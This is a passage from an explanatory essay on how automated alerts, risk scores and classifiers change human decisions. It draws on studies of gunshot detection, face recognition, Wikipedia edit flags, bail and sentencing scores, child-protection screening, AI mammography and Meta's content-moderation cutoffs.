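An alert can also change how hard officers intervene, because those who expect a gunman may draw their own guns sooner. In *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force*, Taylor had 306 officers answer a call about a man trespassing in a firearms simulator. The dispatcher told some officers that the man appeared to have a gun, told others that he seemed to be on the phone, and gave the rest no further information. Among officers told about a gun, about 62 percent shot the man when he pulled out a phone, compared with 28 percent of those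 given no further information and 6 percent of those told about a phone.

The officers had good reason to use the message, since a dispatcher's information is often correct and they had very little time to look. But the large effect came from information about one particular man. A gunshot alert reports gunfire at a location and gives less information about any individual there, so it probably affects an officer's decision to shoot less. Taylor's experiment also took place in a simulator and tested a dispatcher's words rather than a software alert.

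Real cases show that the risk exists but not how common it is. In January 2024 an alert in Chicago's Auburn Gresham neighborhood, probably set off by fireworks, sent officers to look for a shooter. According to an article on Northeastern University's website, they heard a loud bang, and one of them fired toward a boy who had just lit a firecracker, missing him. An accurate alert can also bring an officer into an encounter that ends in a bad decision. In March 2021 a Chicago officer responding to an alert killed 13-year-old Adam Toledo. The alert seems to have been accurate, since prosecutors said that a man with Adam had fired the shots.

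Weapon-detection software scans camera footage for guns. On October 20, 2025, Omnilert's system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, misidentified 16-year-old student Taki Allen's crumpled Doritos bag as a gun. Police arrived with guns drawn, made him kneel, handcuffed him and searched him.

The school district's security staff had already reviewed the image and canceled the alert. The principal told families that she had reported the matter to the school's police officer, who called for support. She had not realized that the alert had been canceled. Staff had corrected the software's error, but the people who acted on the alert did not know. A review can prevent an intervention only if police wait for it, or if a cancellation reaches everyone who received the alert.

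Such mistakes are hard to avoid, because guns in schools are so rare. Let π be the share of objects on camera that are guns, H the share of guns that the software flags, and F the share of harmless objects that it flags. The share of alerts that are correct is

πH / [πH + (1 − π)F].

Suppose one object in a million is a gun, and the software flags 95 percent of guns and only one in 100,000 harmless objects. These invented numbers describe an extremely accurate system, but only about 9 percent of its alerts would be correct. An officer who treats every alert as a probable gunman will usually be wrong, and could point a gun at a child because of a false alert.

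### Faces in a crowd

Live face recognition compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist, and alerts nearby officers to a possible match. London's Metropolitan Police is its main user in Britain. In the year to September 2025, the force scanned about 3.1 million faces, received 2,077 alerts and made 962 arrests, according to its annual report on the technology.

Nearly half of the face recognition alerts led to an arrest, whereas only one in 48 gunshot alerts in Chicago had a matching stop report. The main reason is that a face recognition alert points to someone on a list of people the police already want to speak to, so the officer needs only to check that the match is right. Most of these arrests would probably not have happened at that time and place without the camera, because officers can't memorize thousands of faces. But police would have made some of them later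 anyway, so not all of them are added interventions in the long run.

The Met counted ten false alerts, about one in 300,000 faces and one in 200 alerts. The second figure matters more to an officer deciding whether to trust a match. Eight of the ten people were Black. Ten cases are too few to estimate any racial difference precisely, but they are a reason to check for one.

A low error rate may make officers too slow to accept that a match is wrong. In February 2024 officers stopped Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, near London Bridge after a false match. By his account, they held him for about 20 minutes, asked for his fingerprints, and let him go after he showed them a copy of his passport. If his account is right, the officers' response looks like automation bias.

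The number of interventions also depends on the watchlist. If the police add people wanted for minor offenses, alerts and stops will rise even if the software, the crowd and the officers' judgment stay the same. So a rise in arrests doesn't by itself show that the technology has become better at finding dangerous people.

### Closing a case without an officer

Some detection tools can reduce police encounters. Police in Chula Vista, California, have sent drones to emergency calls since 2018. A drone often arrives before a patrol car, and the pilot can see whether a reported fight is still going on or a reported gun is something else. The department reports that roughly a quarter of flights made it unnecessary to send officers.

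A gunshot alert sends an officer to find out whether anything is wrong, whereas the drone can let police check before an officer meets anyone on the street. If officers do go, they may already know that the man is holding a phone. In Taylor's experiment, having that information made a mistaken shooting much less likely.

Avoiding a trip doesn't always prevent an intervention, though, because the calls a drone pilot can close from the air are mostly those in which officers would have looked around and left. Drones may also add interventions if pilots notice other offenses on the way, or if police start responding to calls they used to ignore. The department's count has no comparison group, so it can't show whether stops fell overall.

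Gunshot alerts would be a good test. When an alert comes without a 911 call, a city could randomly send either a drone or a patrol car, then compare stops, pat-downs and missed victims. Durham police confirmed only 9 percent of such alerts. South Side Weekly reports that Chicago police were far more likely to make an arrest, recover a gun or help a victim when a 911 call accompanied the alert, so the city could still send a patrol car straight to alerts with a call.

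### When operators stop believing the alarm

Repeated false alarms can also reduce interventions because operators learn to ignore the system, which researchers call alert fatigue. Ratcliffe and colleagues suggest that officers may downgrade their response to alerts after finding nothing several times. An officer who has learned that nine in ten alerts turn up nothing has good reason to lower their estimate of p.

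After St. Louis expanded its gunshot detection system in 2013, dispatchers and officers responded more slowly to alerts than to residents' calls, according to CEBCP's *Neighborhood*, a summary of the study by Mares and Blackburn. During the earlier, smaller deployment, dispatch had been faster for alerts. Alert fatigue may explain the change, but officers may also have been overworked. A magazine article by the same researchers, however, reports no difference in how long officers took to reach the scene.

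The evidence from medicine is better. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) found that doctors and nurses became about 30 percent less likely to accept a reminder from medical software with each additional one they received during the same patient visit.

Alert fatigue protects people from unnecessary stops only by making operators less responsive to all alerts, including real emergencies. In Durham, 73 of the alerts that came without a 911 call were confirmed shootings, and in two of them someone had been shot. Cook and Soliman suggest saving effort more selectively, by sending one car instead of two when nobody has called 911 and the sensors detected only one or two shots. Officers would then take weak alerts less seriously because of the evidence about them, rather than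 because they are tired of alerts in general.

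## How a flag or score changes the decision on the same case

Wikipedia volunteers look through recent edits and undo the ones they consider harmful. Those who turn on a feature called RCFilters see a colored mark beside edits that a machine-learning model rates as possibly damaging. Anyone can already see every edit, so this flag changes only how an edit appears in the list, whereas a gunshot alert sends officers to a street they might never have visited.

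TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2021), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, studied the effects of marking possibly damaging edits on 23 language editions of Wikipedia between January 2019 and March 2020. A model scores each edit by its estimated probability of being damaging. Edits above the lowest of three cutoffs are marked yellow ("maybe damaging"), those above the next are marked orange ("likely damaging"), and those above the highest are marked red ("very likely damaging"). The exact cutoffs are arbitrary, so they suit a regression discontinuity design.

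### The jump at the cutoff

Editors remove more of the high-scoring edits even without flags, because those edits tend to be worse. To separate that gradual rise from the effect of the flag, TeBlunthuis and colleagues kept only edits that scored within 0.03 of a cutoff. They then estimated how the removal rate rose with the score on each side, and compared the two estimates at the cutoff itself. Their model was

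log[P / (1 − P)] = w + α(s − c) + τF + β(s − c)F

where P is the probability that another editor undoes the edit within 48 hours, s is the edit's score and c is the cutoff. F is 1 for a flagged edit and 0 for an unflagged one. The slope α describes the gradual rise below the cutoff, β lets the slope change above it, and w lets each language edition have its own overall level. At the cutoff, s − c is zero, so a flagged and an unflagged edit differ only by τ. At the lowest cutoff τ was 1.23, which means the flag multiplied the odds of removal by e^1.23, or about 3.4.

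These are the estimated removal rates for the English edition, with 95 percent intervals:

| Cutoff | Just below | Just above |
|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging | 5.5–5.8% | 16.8–17.7% |
| Likely damaging | 24.3–25.8% | 46.1–48.7% |
| Very likely damaging | 72.1–73.5% | 79.5–81.0% |

At the middle cutoff, the mark determined whether the edit survived in roughly 22 of every 100 cases. The result at the highest cutoff is less certain, because bots on some editions undo edits that score above it. At the two lower cutoffs, it is hard to think of another cause, because the cutoffs differed between editions and changed over time, and editors have little control over their edits' scores.

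The jump is consistent with moderators acting rationally. The list shows them a color rather than a score, so they can't tell an edit just above the orange cutoff from one just below the red cutoff. A moderator who treats every orange edit as average for its color will be about right overall but too harsh on edits just above the orange cutoff.

### Attention or threshold?

A flag could raise removals by getting moderators to open edits they would have skipped, or by making them readier to remove an edit once they have opened it. Two invented examples, each starting with 1,000 edits near the lowest cutoff, give almost exactly the removal rates in the study:

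| | Examined | Removed | Removed, as a share of those examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention changes: no flag | 100 | 56 | 56% |
| Attention changes: flag | 300 | 168 | 56% |
| Threshold changes: no flag | 300 | 56 | 19% |
| Threshold changes: flag | 300 | 168 | 56% |

Nobody recorded which edits moderators looked at, so we can't distinguish these two possibilities from the removal rates. Disputes give some indication, because if flags lowered the threshold for removing an edit, the extra removals should be less clearly justified and other editors should object to more of them. TeBlunthuis and colleagues counted a removal as disputed if a third editor reversed it.

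Disputes did not become more common. Among removals of edits by people without an account, the disputed share fell from 3.08 to 2.81 percent at the middle cutoff and from 3.33 to 2.92 percent at the highest, with no detectable change at the lowest. For registered editors without a user page, Wikipedia's version of a profile, the share did not detectably change at any cutoff.

At the middle cutoff, the flag raised removals of edits by unregistered people from 335 to 502 per 1,000. Disputed removals rose from about 10 to 14, so roughly 4 of the 167 added removals were disputed. That share, 2.3 percent, is lower than the roughly 3 percent among removals that would have happened without the flag. The added removals look at least as sound as the rest, which favors the attention explanation.

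This evidence is limited because a removal goes undisputed if nobody notices it. Many edits near the lowest cutoff come from well-meaning newcomers, who may not know how to object and may just leave. Third editors may also have seen the flag and deferred to it. In that case, the flag would have made wrong removals both more common and less likely to be disputed.

The flags also affected some editors much more than others:

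| Cutoff and editor | Removed, just below | Removed, just above |
|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging, no account | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| Maybe damaging, has an account | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Likely damaging, no account | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| Likely damaging, has an account | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| Maybe damaging, account but no user page | 5.6% | 18.1% |
| Maybe damaging, account and user page | 4.0% | 7.4% |

Without a flag, an edit at the lowest cutoff was about three times as likely to be removed if its editor had no account. Moderators seem to use the missing account as a clue about where to look. The flag led them to edits by registered users that they would otherwise have passed over, and the gap in removal rates narrowed from 8.9 to 4.9 percentage points. This also fits the explanation that flags direct moderators' attention.

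The last two rows don't fit as well with the idea that flags only draw attention. The list shows the name of an editor without a user page in red, which suggests a newcomer, and flags raised removals of those editors' work far more than removals of established editors' work. If flags only drew attention, both groups should have received similar extra scrutiny. Perhaps established editors' edits were better than their scores implied, or perhaps moderators combined the flag with the red name and needed less evidence from the edit itself, which would be a change in how they decide. Flags probably both drew moderators' attention and changed how they decided.

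A platform could test whether a flag changes moderators' decisions by having them open a random sample of edits and showing the flag on only half of them. Because moderators would examine every edit in the sample, any difference in removals between the two halves would come from their decisions rather than from which edits they opened.

### A jump at the cutoff without a rise in the total

The size of the jump does not show how many removals flags added across Wikipedia, because volunteers have limited time and may check flagged edits instead of unflagged ones. Suppose that without flags they would have removed 11.5 percent of edits on both sides of the lowest cutoff. With flags, they check more edits above the cutoff and fewer below it, so removals fall to 5.7 percent just below and rise to 17.3 percent just above. The jump is 11.6 points, but total removals near the cutoff haven't changed.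 TeBlunthuis and colleagues tried to compare removals before and after the model was introduced, but the rate varied too much over time for them to measure an effect.

Virginia began giving judges risk scores at felony sentencing in the early 2000s. For people convicted of nonviolent crimes, a low score came with a recommendation to avoid jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that defendants who scored just low enough for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter.

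Yet the scores had no net effect on incarceration. Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants who were eligible for scoring with those who were not, before and after the policy began. For nonviolent offenders, the estimated changes in incarceration and sentence length were precise and close to zero. Judges had become more lenient toward people with low scores and harsher toward people with high ones, apparently because they had come to count a missing recommendation against a defendant.

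Judges also often departed from the scores. Fewer than half of the people recommended for a sentence without jail or prison received one. Judges were especially reluctant to lock up young defendants, who get high scores because age is a strong predictor of reoffending. Full compliance with the scores would have raised young people's chance of incarceration by 15 percentage points relative to older people, but the actual increase was 4. Judges seemed to use the scores less over time, and Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges did not find them useful. There was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. In the version published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac likewise report no detectable reduction in incarceration or gain in public safety.

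The state designed a separate risk score for sex offenders to allow longer sentences for those at high risk, with no provision for shorter ones. People who scored just above a cutoff got sentences 34 percent longer than those just below. Overall, however, incarceration and sentence lengths for sex offenders fell, which shows how far a tool's effect can differ from its designers' aims. Stevenson and Doleac think a low score may have protected judges politically, because they could point to it if the person reoffended. In interviews, many judges said that releasing someone who reoffends is worse for them than locking up someone who would not have. This explanation is speculative, and the number of sex offenders was fairly small.

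### When only the recommendation changed

A judge has to decide every case that reaches the court, so scores can increase interventions there only by changing the judge's estimate of the risk or the consequences the judge expects from each choice. Flags on Wikipedia, by contrast, may increase interventions by revealing cases that would otherwise go unseen.

A change in Kentucky law happened to separate those two possibilities. When someone was arrested, a court employee phoned a judge, described the case and said whether a checklist rated the person's risk as low, moderate or high. The judge decided within minutes whether to require money for release. In June 2011, a new law recommended release without money for everyone at low or moderate risk. The checklist stayed the same, and judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

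Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, analyzed about 131,000 cases from this period, building on Megan Stevenson's earlier study of the reform. Before the law, judges released people without money bail in 32 percent of cases. Afterward, such releases rose 10 to 15 percentage points more among people at low or moderate risk than among people at high risk, for whom the law made no recommendation. Judges still required money bail in roughly half of the cases where the law advised against it.

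The recommendation also raised lenient decisions by about half in cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk. Judges may have treated the two groups differently even before the law because their labels differed. To separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the label, Albright subtracted the gap in lenient decisions at the boundary before June 2011 from the gap afterward.

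Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the blame a judge would face if a released person committed a crime. In the threshold formula, this lowers m, the expected punishment for failing to act when action was warranted. With the earlier invented numbers, an m of 5 gives a threshold of 0.53 and 467 interventions in 1,000 cases. If a recommendation halves m, the threshold rises to 0.64 and interventions fall to 360, even though the judge has learned nothing new about the defendants.

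Other explanations also fit. Some judges may have felt that they ought to follow the legislature, since the recommendation came in a statute. Overriding it took a few extra words, which slightly raised k, the cost of acting. The recommendation may also have given judges some information. From the label "moderate," they could tell only that a person was riskier than someone at low risk. A judge who learned that the legislature favored releasing people at moderate risk might have concluded that the risk was smaller than it sounded. Whichever explanation is right, judges changed their decisions without receiving a new score for any defendant.

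The effect was smaller for Black defendants than for White defendants with the same score. Albright attributes this mainly to differences between judges. Those who handled more cases with Black defendants followed the recommendation less, possibly because they expected it to give them less political protection.

A recommendation to detain would probably make a judge more likely to detain, because a judge who ignores it takes on more blame than one who never received it. Milwaukee's district attorney faced calls for removal over the low bail set for a person who then killed six people, partly because the amount did not fit the risk assessment. A commander might similarly worry about being blamed for rejecting a recommended target. But following a score can also be risky for a judge who doubts it. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of criminal court judges, points out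 that scores can misrepresent risk, which can undermine the legitimacy of the officials who rely on them.

### A randomized trial in Wisconsin

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the first randomized trial of risk scores in court, which involved a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court staff calculated scores for everyone who appeared after an arrest. The judge received the scores and a recommendation if the last digit of the case number was even, and decided without them if it was odd.

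The first year's data cover 1,891 cases. A signature bond, the mildest option, requires only a signed promise to return to court:

| Judge's decision | Without scores | With scores |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 705 (74.8%) | 705 (74.4%) |
| Cash bond, up to $1,000 | 132 (14.0%) | 130 (13.7%) |
| Cash bond, over $1,000 | 106 (11.2%) | 113 (11.9%) |
| All cases | 943 | 948 |

The share who had to pay rose by 0.4 percentage points. Allowing for chance, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 3.5 points to a rise of about 4, which rules out a change as large as Kentucky's. A recommendation had much less room to make a difference in Dane County, because the judge there already chose the mildest option in three quarters of cases. Kentucky's law recommended leniency for 90 percent of people at a time when judges granted it to 32 percent.

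An average effect near zero can hide opposite effects on different people. Imai and colleagues found signs that scores made the judge more lenient toward women and stricter toward men with high scores. In the raw figures, the share of women who had to pay fell from 21 to 16 percent, while the share of men rose from 26 to 28 percent. Either change could easily be due to chance, and Imai and colleagues treat the pattern as only suggestive. The data are preliminary and come from a 30-month trial, so the finding of little overall effect could also change.

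### Child protection: the same number of investigations

Social workers who receive reports of child abuse or neglect have to choose which families to investigate, usually without enough staff to visit them all. Choosing wrongly can frighten an innocent family or leave a child in danger. A high risk score might make workers investigate more often, if only to avoid having ignored it.

Grimon and Mills (2025) tested this in *Better Together?* with 4,681 children in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to discuss new reports. For a randomly chosen half of households, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the child's chance of entering foster care within two years, which ranged from below 0.5 percent at a score of 1 to 48 percent at a score of 20. The model did not use the new allegation. It drew mostly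 on the family's past contact with the agency, and workers could already look up nearly all of that information.

Workers wrote down the score in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could see it, but they did not investigate more families. The investigation rate stayed at about 30 percent of reports, and the trial should have been large enough to detect a change of around five percentage points. Workers did not investigate children with high scores more often either. Many of those children already had open cases or recent investigations, and a new complaint about a family with a long history can still be trivial.

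Teams that could see the score investigated more children whose later hospital records showed signs of harm, and fewer who were in better health. Later hospital admissions for injury were 21 percent lower among children whose teams could see the score (p = 0.068), and an index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The first result narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance and the second narrowly passes it, so the benefit to children is less certain than the change in who was investigated.

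A score may improve decisions even if workers do not follow it. Grimon and Mills examined the notes from team meetings and think the score saved workers from piecing together the family's history, which left them more time for the current allegation. If so, the score changed what workers paid attention to within a case, whereas flags on Wikipedia may change which cases moderators open.

The score may also have prevented some unwarranted investigations. When workers couldn't see it, they were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-median scores than other children with similar scores. They investigated the two groups at similar rates when the score was shown. Seeing a low score could have corrected an exaggerated impression of risk. However, the size of the change is very uncertain because the sample included only 170 Black children, and one of the groups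 compared had only 23.

The number of investigations may have stayed steady largely because staff was limited. Legal, financial and time constraints leave an agency little room to investigate more families, whatever its workers think of the scores. Bail judges face no such limit, so Kentucky's judges could become more lenient overall. An agency with spare investigators might have used the same scores to open more cases. At another agency, a trial by Fitzpatrick and colleagues found some change in investigation rates, according to Grimon and Mills, but the trial was disrupted by the pandemic and was too small to detect effects on children.

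### Finding more without more false alarms

In Swedish breast screening, AI software increased correct recalls of women for further tests, with no measurable rise in wrong ones. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read every scan in the group without AI. In the other group, according to Lund University, the software gave each scan a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them to check.

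*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an early analysis of 80,033 women in which radiologists recalled 2.2 percent of women with AI and 2.0 percent without. The false-positive rate was 1.5 percent in both groups. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. They therefore recalled about two more women per 1,000 with AI, and at least one of those extra recalls found a cancer.

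The final results point the same way:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom radiologists correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The signal detection measure d′, which reflects how well radiologists distinguished women with cancer from those without, rose from 2.81 to 3.03. If radiologists had only lowered their threshold for recall, they would have caught more cancers but also recalled more healthy women. The difference in the share of cancers caught was statistically significant (p = 0.031), according to epocrates. The fall in cancers found between screenings was not statistically significant, but HealthDay reports that the trial met its aim of showing that screening with AI was no worse on that measure.

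The benefit of detecting more cancers would be doubtful if many of them would never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, argues that this is unlikely, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Invasive cancers are more likely to become dangerous, and they are easier to treat when small.

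The paper also reports that radiologists found more cancers while doing 44 percent less reading. The software reduced scrutiny of low-risk scans and kept two readers for the others. The trial changed the number of readers and added the marks at the same time, so it can't show which change helped. Two studies without random assignment also found more cancers with AI, and in one, false positives fell by 32 percent.

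Medical follow-up made it possible to check for both unnecessary recalls and missed cancers. Further tests usually show whether a recall was warranted, and many missed cancers are diagnosed before the next screening. By contrast, a judge who keeps someone in jail never learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released. When a volunteer wrongly removes a Wikipedia edit, the mistake is usually found only if another editor happens to notice it.

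## What happened to removals when platforms changed their automated detection

Removals on Wikipedia jumped at the scores that trigger a flag, but a volunteer still decides whether to undo each edit. On the largest social media platforms, the software itself usually removes the post. In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed 23.8 million posts and other items in the European Union, 81 percent of them automatically, according to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). The operators who matter most here are the managers who decide how confident the software must be before it acts, because one change to that setting can affect millions of posts.

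### Moving a cutoff

A classifier is a model that scores each post by how likely it is to break a rule. Depending on the score, Meta's software may remove a post, show it to fewer people, leave it alone or send it to human reviewers. Reviewers see the most severe and fastest-spreading cases first. They also review cases that users report.

Suppose a classifier scores a million posts, 5,000 of which break the rules, and the company automatically removes everything above a cutoff:

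| Cutoff | Removals | Mistaken removals | Share of removals that are correct | Rule-breaking posts left up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4,000 | 1,250 | 69% | 2,250 |
| 0.90 | 2,000 | 250 | 88% | 3,250 |
| 0.95 | 1,000 | 50 | 95% | 4,050 |

Raising the cutoff from 0.80 to 0.90 halves removals and cuts mistakes by four fifths, although the model is no better at telling which posts break the rules. The higher cutoff also leaves up another 1,000 posts that break them. The company could instead send posts that score between 0.80 and 0.90 to reviewers, who would have to read 2,000 posts to find those 1,000.

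User reports can catch some of what the software misses, but many don't lead to removal. People in the EU sent Facebook about 654,000 notices of allegedly illegal content in the first half of 2025, and Meta removed or restricted the content in about 19 percent of cases. Reports also depend on someone seeing a post and objecting to it, which may never happen in a group whose members all agree with it.

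### What Meta changed in January 2025

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would keep searching for illegal content and severe violations, but would rely more on user reports for the rest. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes how the company tried to reduce mistakes in the United States. It switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the cutoffs of others, and sometimes required several layers of review before a removal. It also gave some classifiers more signals to make them more accurate. Only this last change clearly improves the software's accuracy, and the others mostly make it act less often.

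Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) reports that Facebook's spam removals fell from 730 million in the last quarter of 2024 to 366 million in the first quarter of 2025. Removals for hateful content fell to 3.4 million, the lowest since 2018.

However, Meta had also rewritten its hate speech policy to allow some posts about immigrants and LGBTQ people that it had previously banned. Removals for hate speech would therefore have fallen even if Meta had not changed its software, and the totals don't separate the effects of the two changes. The spam figures don't have this problem, since the rewrite concerned hate speech, but they also depend on how much spam people try to post, which varies from quarter to quarter.

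In several policy areas, there was a drop in the share of removed content that Meta found before any user reported it. This is better evidence that detection mattered. Narrower rules alone would probably have reduced removals of both user-reported content and content Meta found itself, whereas cutting back automated searching mainly reduces the share that software finds first.

Meta cut back only in some areas. In the first half of 2026, it acted on 33.2 million pieces of child sexual exploitation content and found more than 97 percent of them proactively, according to *5.3 million child exploitation content pieces acted on in India* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

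### Why fewer removals mean fewer mistakes

Meta reported that it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025. By the next quarter the reduction was more than 75 percent, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

A platform can reduce its wrongful removals just by removing fewer posts. In the invented example, suppose the company keeps the cutoff at 0.80 but switches the classifier off for a random half of all posts. Removals fall from 4,000 to 2,000, and wrongful removals fall from 1,250 to 625. The company can announce that it has halved its mistakes, though its remaining removals are as likely to be wrong as before. Social Media Today likewise noted that less enforcement inevitably means fewer mistakes.

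Precision, the share of removals that were correct, avoids this problem. It stays at 69 percent if the company switches the classifier off for half of all posts, but rises to 88 percent if it raises the cutoff to 0.90. Meta estimates precision by having people re-examine a sample of the content it removed (Meta, *Precision*, 2025). Reviewers can also make mistakes, so two people may check the same item, with a third to settle disagreements.

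Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the company's first global figures for precision, the share of removals that were correct: more than 90 percent for Facebook and more than 87 percent for Instagram. By the end of June 2026, precision was about 91 percent for Facebook and 92 percent for Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). There is no directly comparable figure from before the cutback, but Meta estimated that, excluding large spam attacks, one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, which corresponds to a precision of 80 to 90 percent.

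These figures suggest that some of the 75 percent fall in mistakes came from removing less, since better judgment can hardly explain all of it. Suppose the share of removals that were wrong fell from 20 to 9 percent, which is about the largest improvement the figures allow. With the same number of removals, mistakes would have fallen by 55 percent, so a 75 percent fall would also require 44 percent fewer removals. If the share fell only from 10 to 9 percent, it would require 72 percent fewer removals. The calculation is rough because the 75 percent is for the United States and the precision figures are global.

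Meta also points out that it wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of everything people posted in the third quarter of 2025. This is a poor measure of accuracy because most posts come nowhere near breaking a rule, so even a careless system would score well. The journalist Hannah Nightingale reported that the same quarter's data show more than 36.5 million mistaken removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram.

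Precision also has a weakness, because a platform can raise it by removing only the most obvious cases. With a cutoff of 0.95 in the example, 95 percent of removals are correct, but four fifths of the rule-breaking posts stay up. Leaving those posts up is also a mistake, but neither precision nor Meta's count of mistaken removals includes it. The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026) concerns one such post, a fake video that contained hate speech against refugees. The board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, overruled the company's decision to leave it up.

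### What stayed up

To estimate how much rule-breaking content people still see, Meta uses prevalence, the share of content views that go to posts that break its rules. In the first quarter after the cutback, prevalence stayed about the same for most kinds of violation. On Facebook, bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.07–0.08 percent, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. Violent and graphic content rose further:

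| Period | Violent and graphic content, share of views on Facebook | Meta's main explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | About 0.09% | People shared more of it, and Meta was trying to reduce mistakes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | Rose again | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Reviewer training and new workflows, which changed how samples were labeled |
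| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to proactive detection |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

These figures may mean that much of the earlier automation achieved little. Meta removed far less, but users were about as likely as before to come across most kinds of rule-breaking content. The software may have mostly been removing harmless posts or posts that few people would have seen. User reports may also have caught many of the posts that reached a large audience.

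The cutback may instead have left more harassment and violence in view. Even a rise of 0.01 percentage points in prevalence means one more view of such content in every 10,000, on a platform with billions of posts a day. And because prevalence is an average, harassment of a few hundred politicians could double without visibly affecting it.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns against online abuse, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025 (Hutchinson, *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment*, 2026). Violent threats against US lawmakers also rose steeply after Meta eased moderation (eNCA, *Threats to US lawmakers spiked after Meta eased moderation*, 2026). But these are before-and-after comparisons, and people may have become angrier at politicians for reasons unrelated to moderation. Meta has rejected similar claims that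 its 2025 policy changes fueled a rise in antisemitic content (The Jerusalem Post, *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*).

The rise in the prevalence of violent and graphic content in the second quarter of 2025 is the clearest evidence of a downside, because Meta itself attributed it to its efforts to reduce mistakes. Prevalence fell at the end of the year after the company adjusted its detection. The size of the effect is uncertain because, although prevalence in the third quarter was about three times what it was in late 2024, Meta says that quarter's increase came largely from changes in how reviewers labeled the samples.

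Prevalence can't be used to answer the question for hate speech, because if a rule becomes narrower, the posts it no longer covers drop out of the measure, even if they upset people as much as before. A better test would apply the same definition to posts from before and after the change.

### Language models and a new rise in mistakes

Meta first used large language models to remove posts from reviewers' queues when the models classified them as harmless with high confidence. Later in 2025, it found that the newest models detected fake celebrity accounts better than its existing software and human reviewers did. It planned to move to such models over the next few years and have people review fewer of the cases that are easy to automate.

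By mid-2026 Meta credited language models with reducing adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11 percent of views to 0.07–0.08 percent in half a year. Overall precision was about 91 percent, so the extra detection does not seem to have caused a large increase in mistakes. As in the Swedish breast-screening trial, the software may have detected more without raising more false alarms.

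Two things make this less certain. The precision figure covers all types of content together, so it could hide a decline for nudity alone. Meta had also announced in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (March 2026) that it would use AI to measure prevalence in its next reports. If the models that search for nudity and the models that measure it miss the same kinds of image, prevalence will appear to fall even if people see just as much nudity.

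Mistakes have not fallen steadily either. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug more than doubled Meta's false positives for what the company called a very brief period. Human moderators also make mistakes, but they rarely all start making the same mistake at once.

*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that Meta's AI was deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake, and that users who appealed often reached only more AI. Removing an account is far more severe than removing a post, but Meta's precision figure covers only content. In the EU, Meta closed 108.7 million Facebook accounts in the first half of 2025, 97 percent of them automatically. Nearly all the closures were for problems with account integrity, a category that includes fake accounts. Users filed 3.8 million complaints about closures, and Meta restored about 862,000 accounts.

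### When most hate speech stays up

On Twitter in 2022, the problem with hate speech was mostly that too little was removed, although critics of automated moderation often assume that it removes too much. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) began with 375 million tweets, nearly all those posted publicly on one day in September 2022. Native speakers of eight languages labeled a sample of 540,000 using the platform's own definition of hate. The researchers checked five months later which ones were still online.

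About 80 percent of the hateful tweets were still online. Users may have deleted some of the missing ones themselves, and only 8.6 percent had disappeared because Twitter suspended the account. After adjusting for other differences, scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets, and adult content was 17 points more likely. Hateful tweets were only 0.2 to 2.8 points more likely to disappear, depending on the analysis. Openly violent hate did not disappear measurably more often than other hate.

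Elon Musk took over Twitter during the five months, but Tonneau and colleagues attribute the low removal rate mainly to the earlier management, whose team stayed in place for about the first month. The low rate also does not show that Twitter's removals were accurate, since a platform can leave most hate speech up and still remove many harmless posts.

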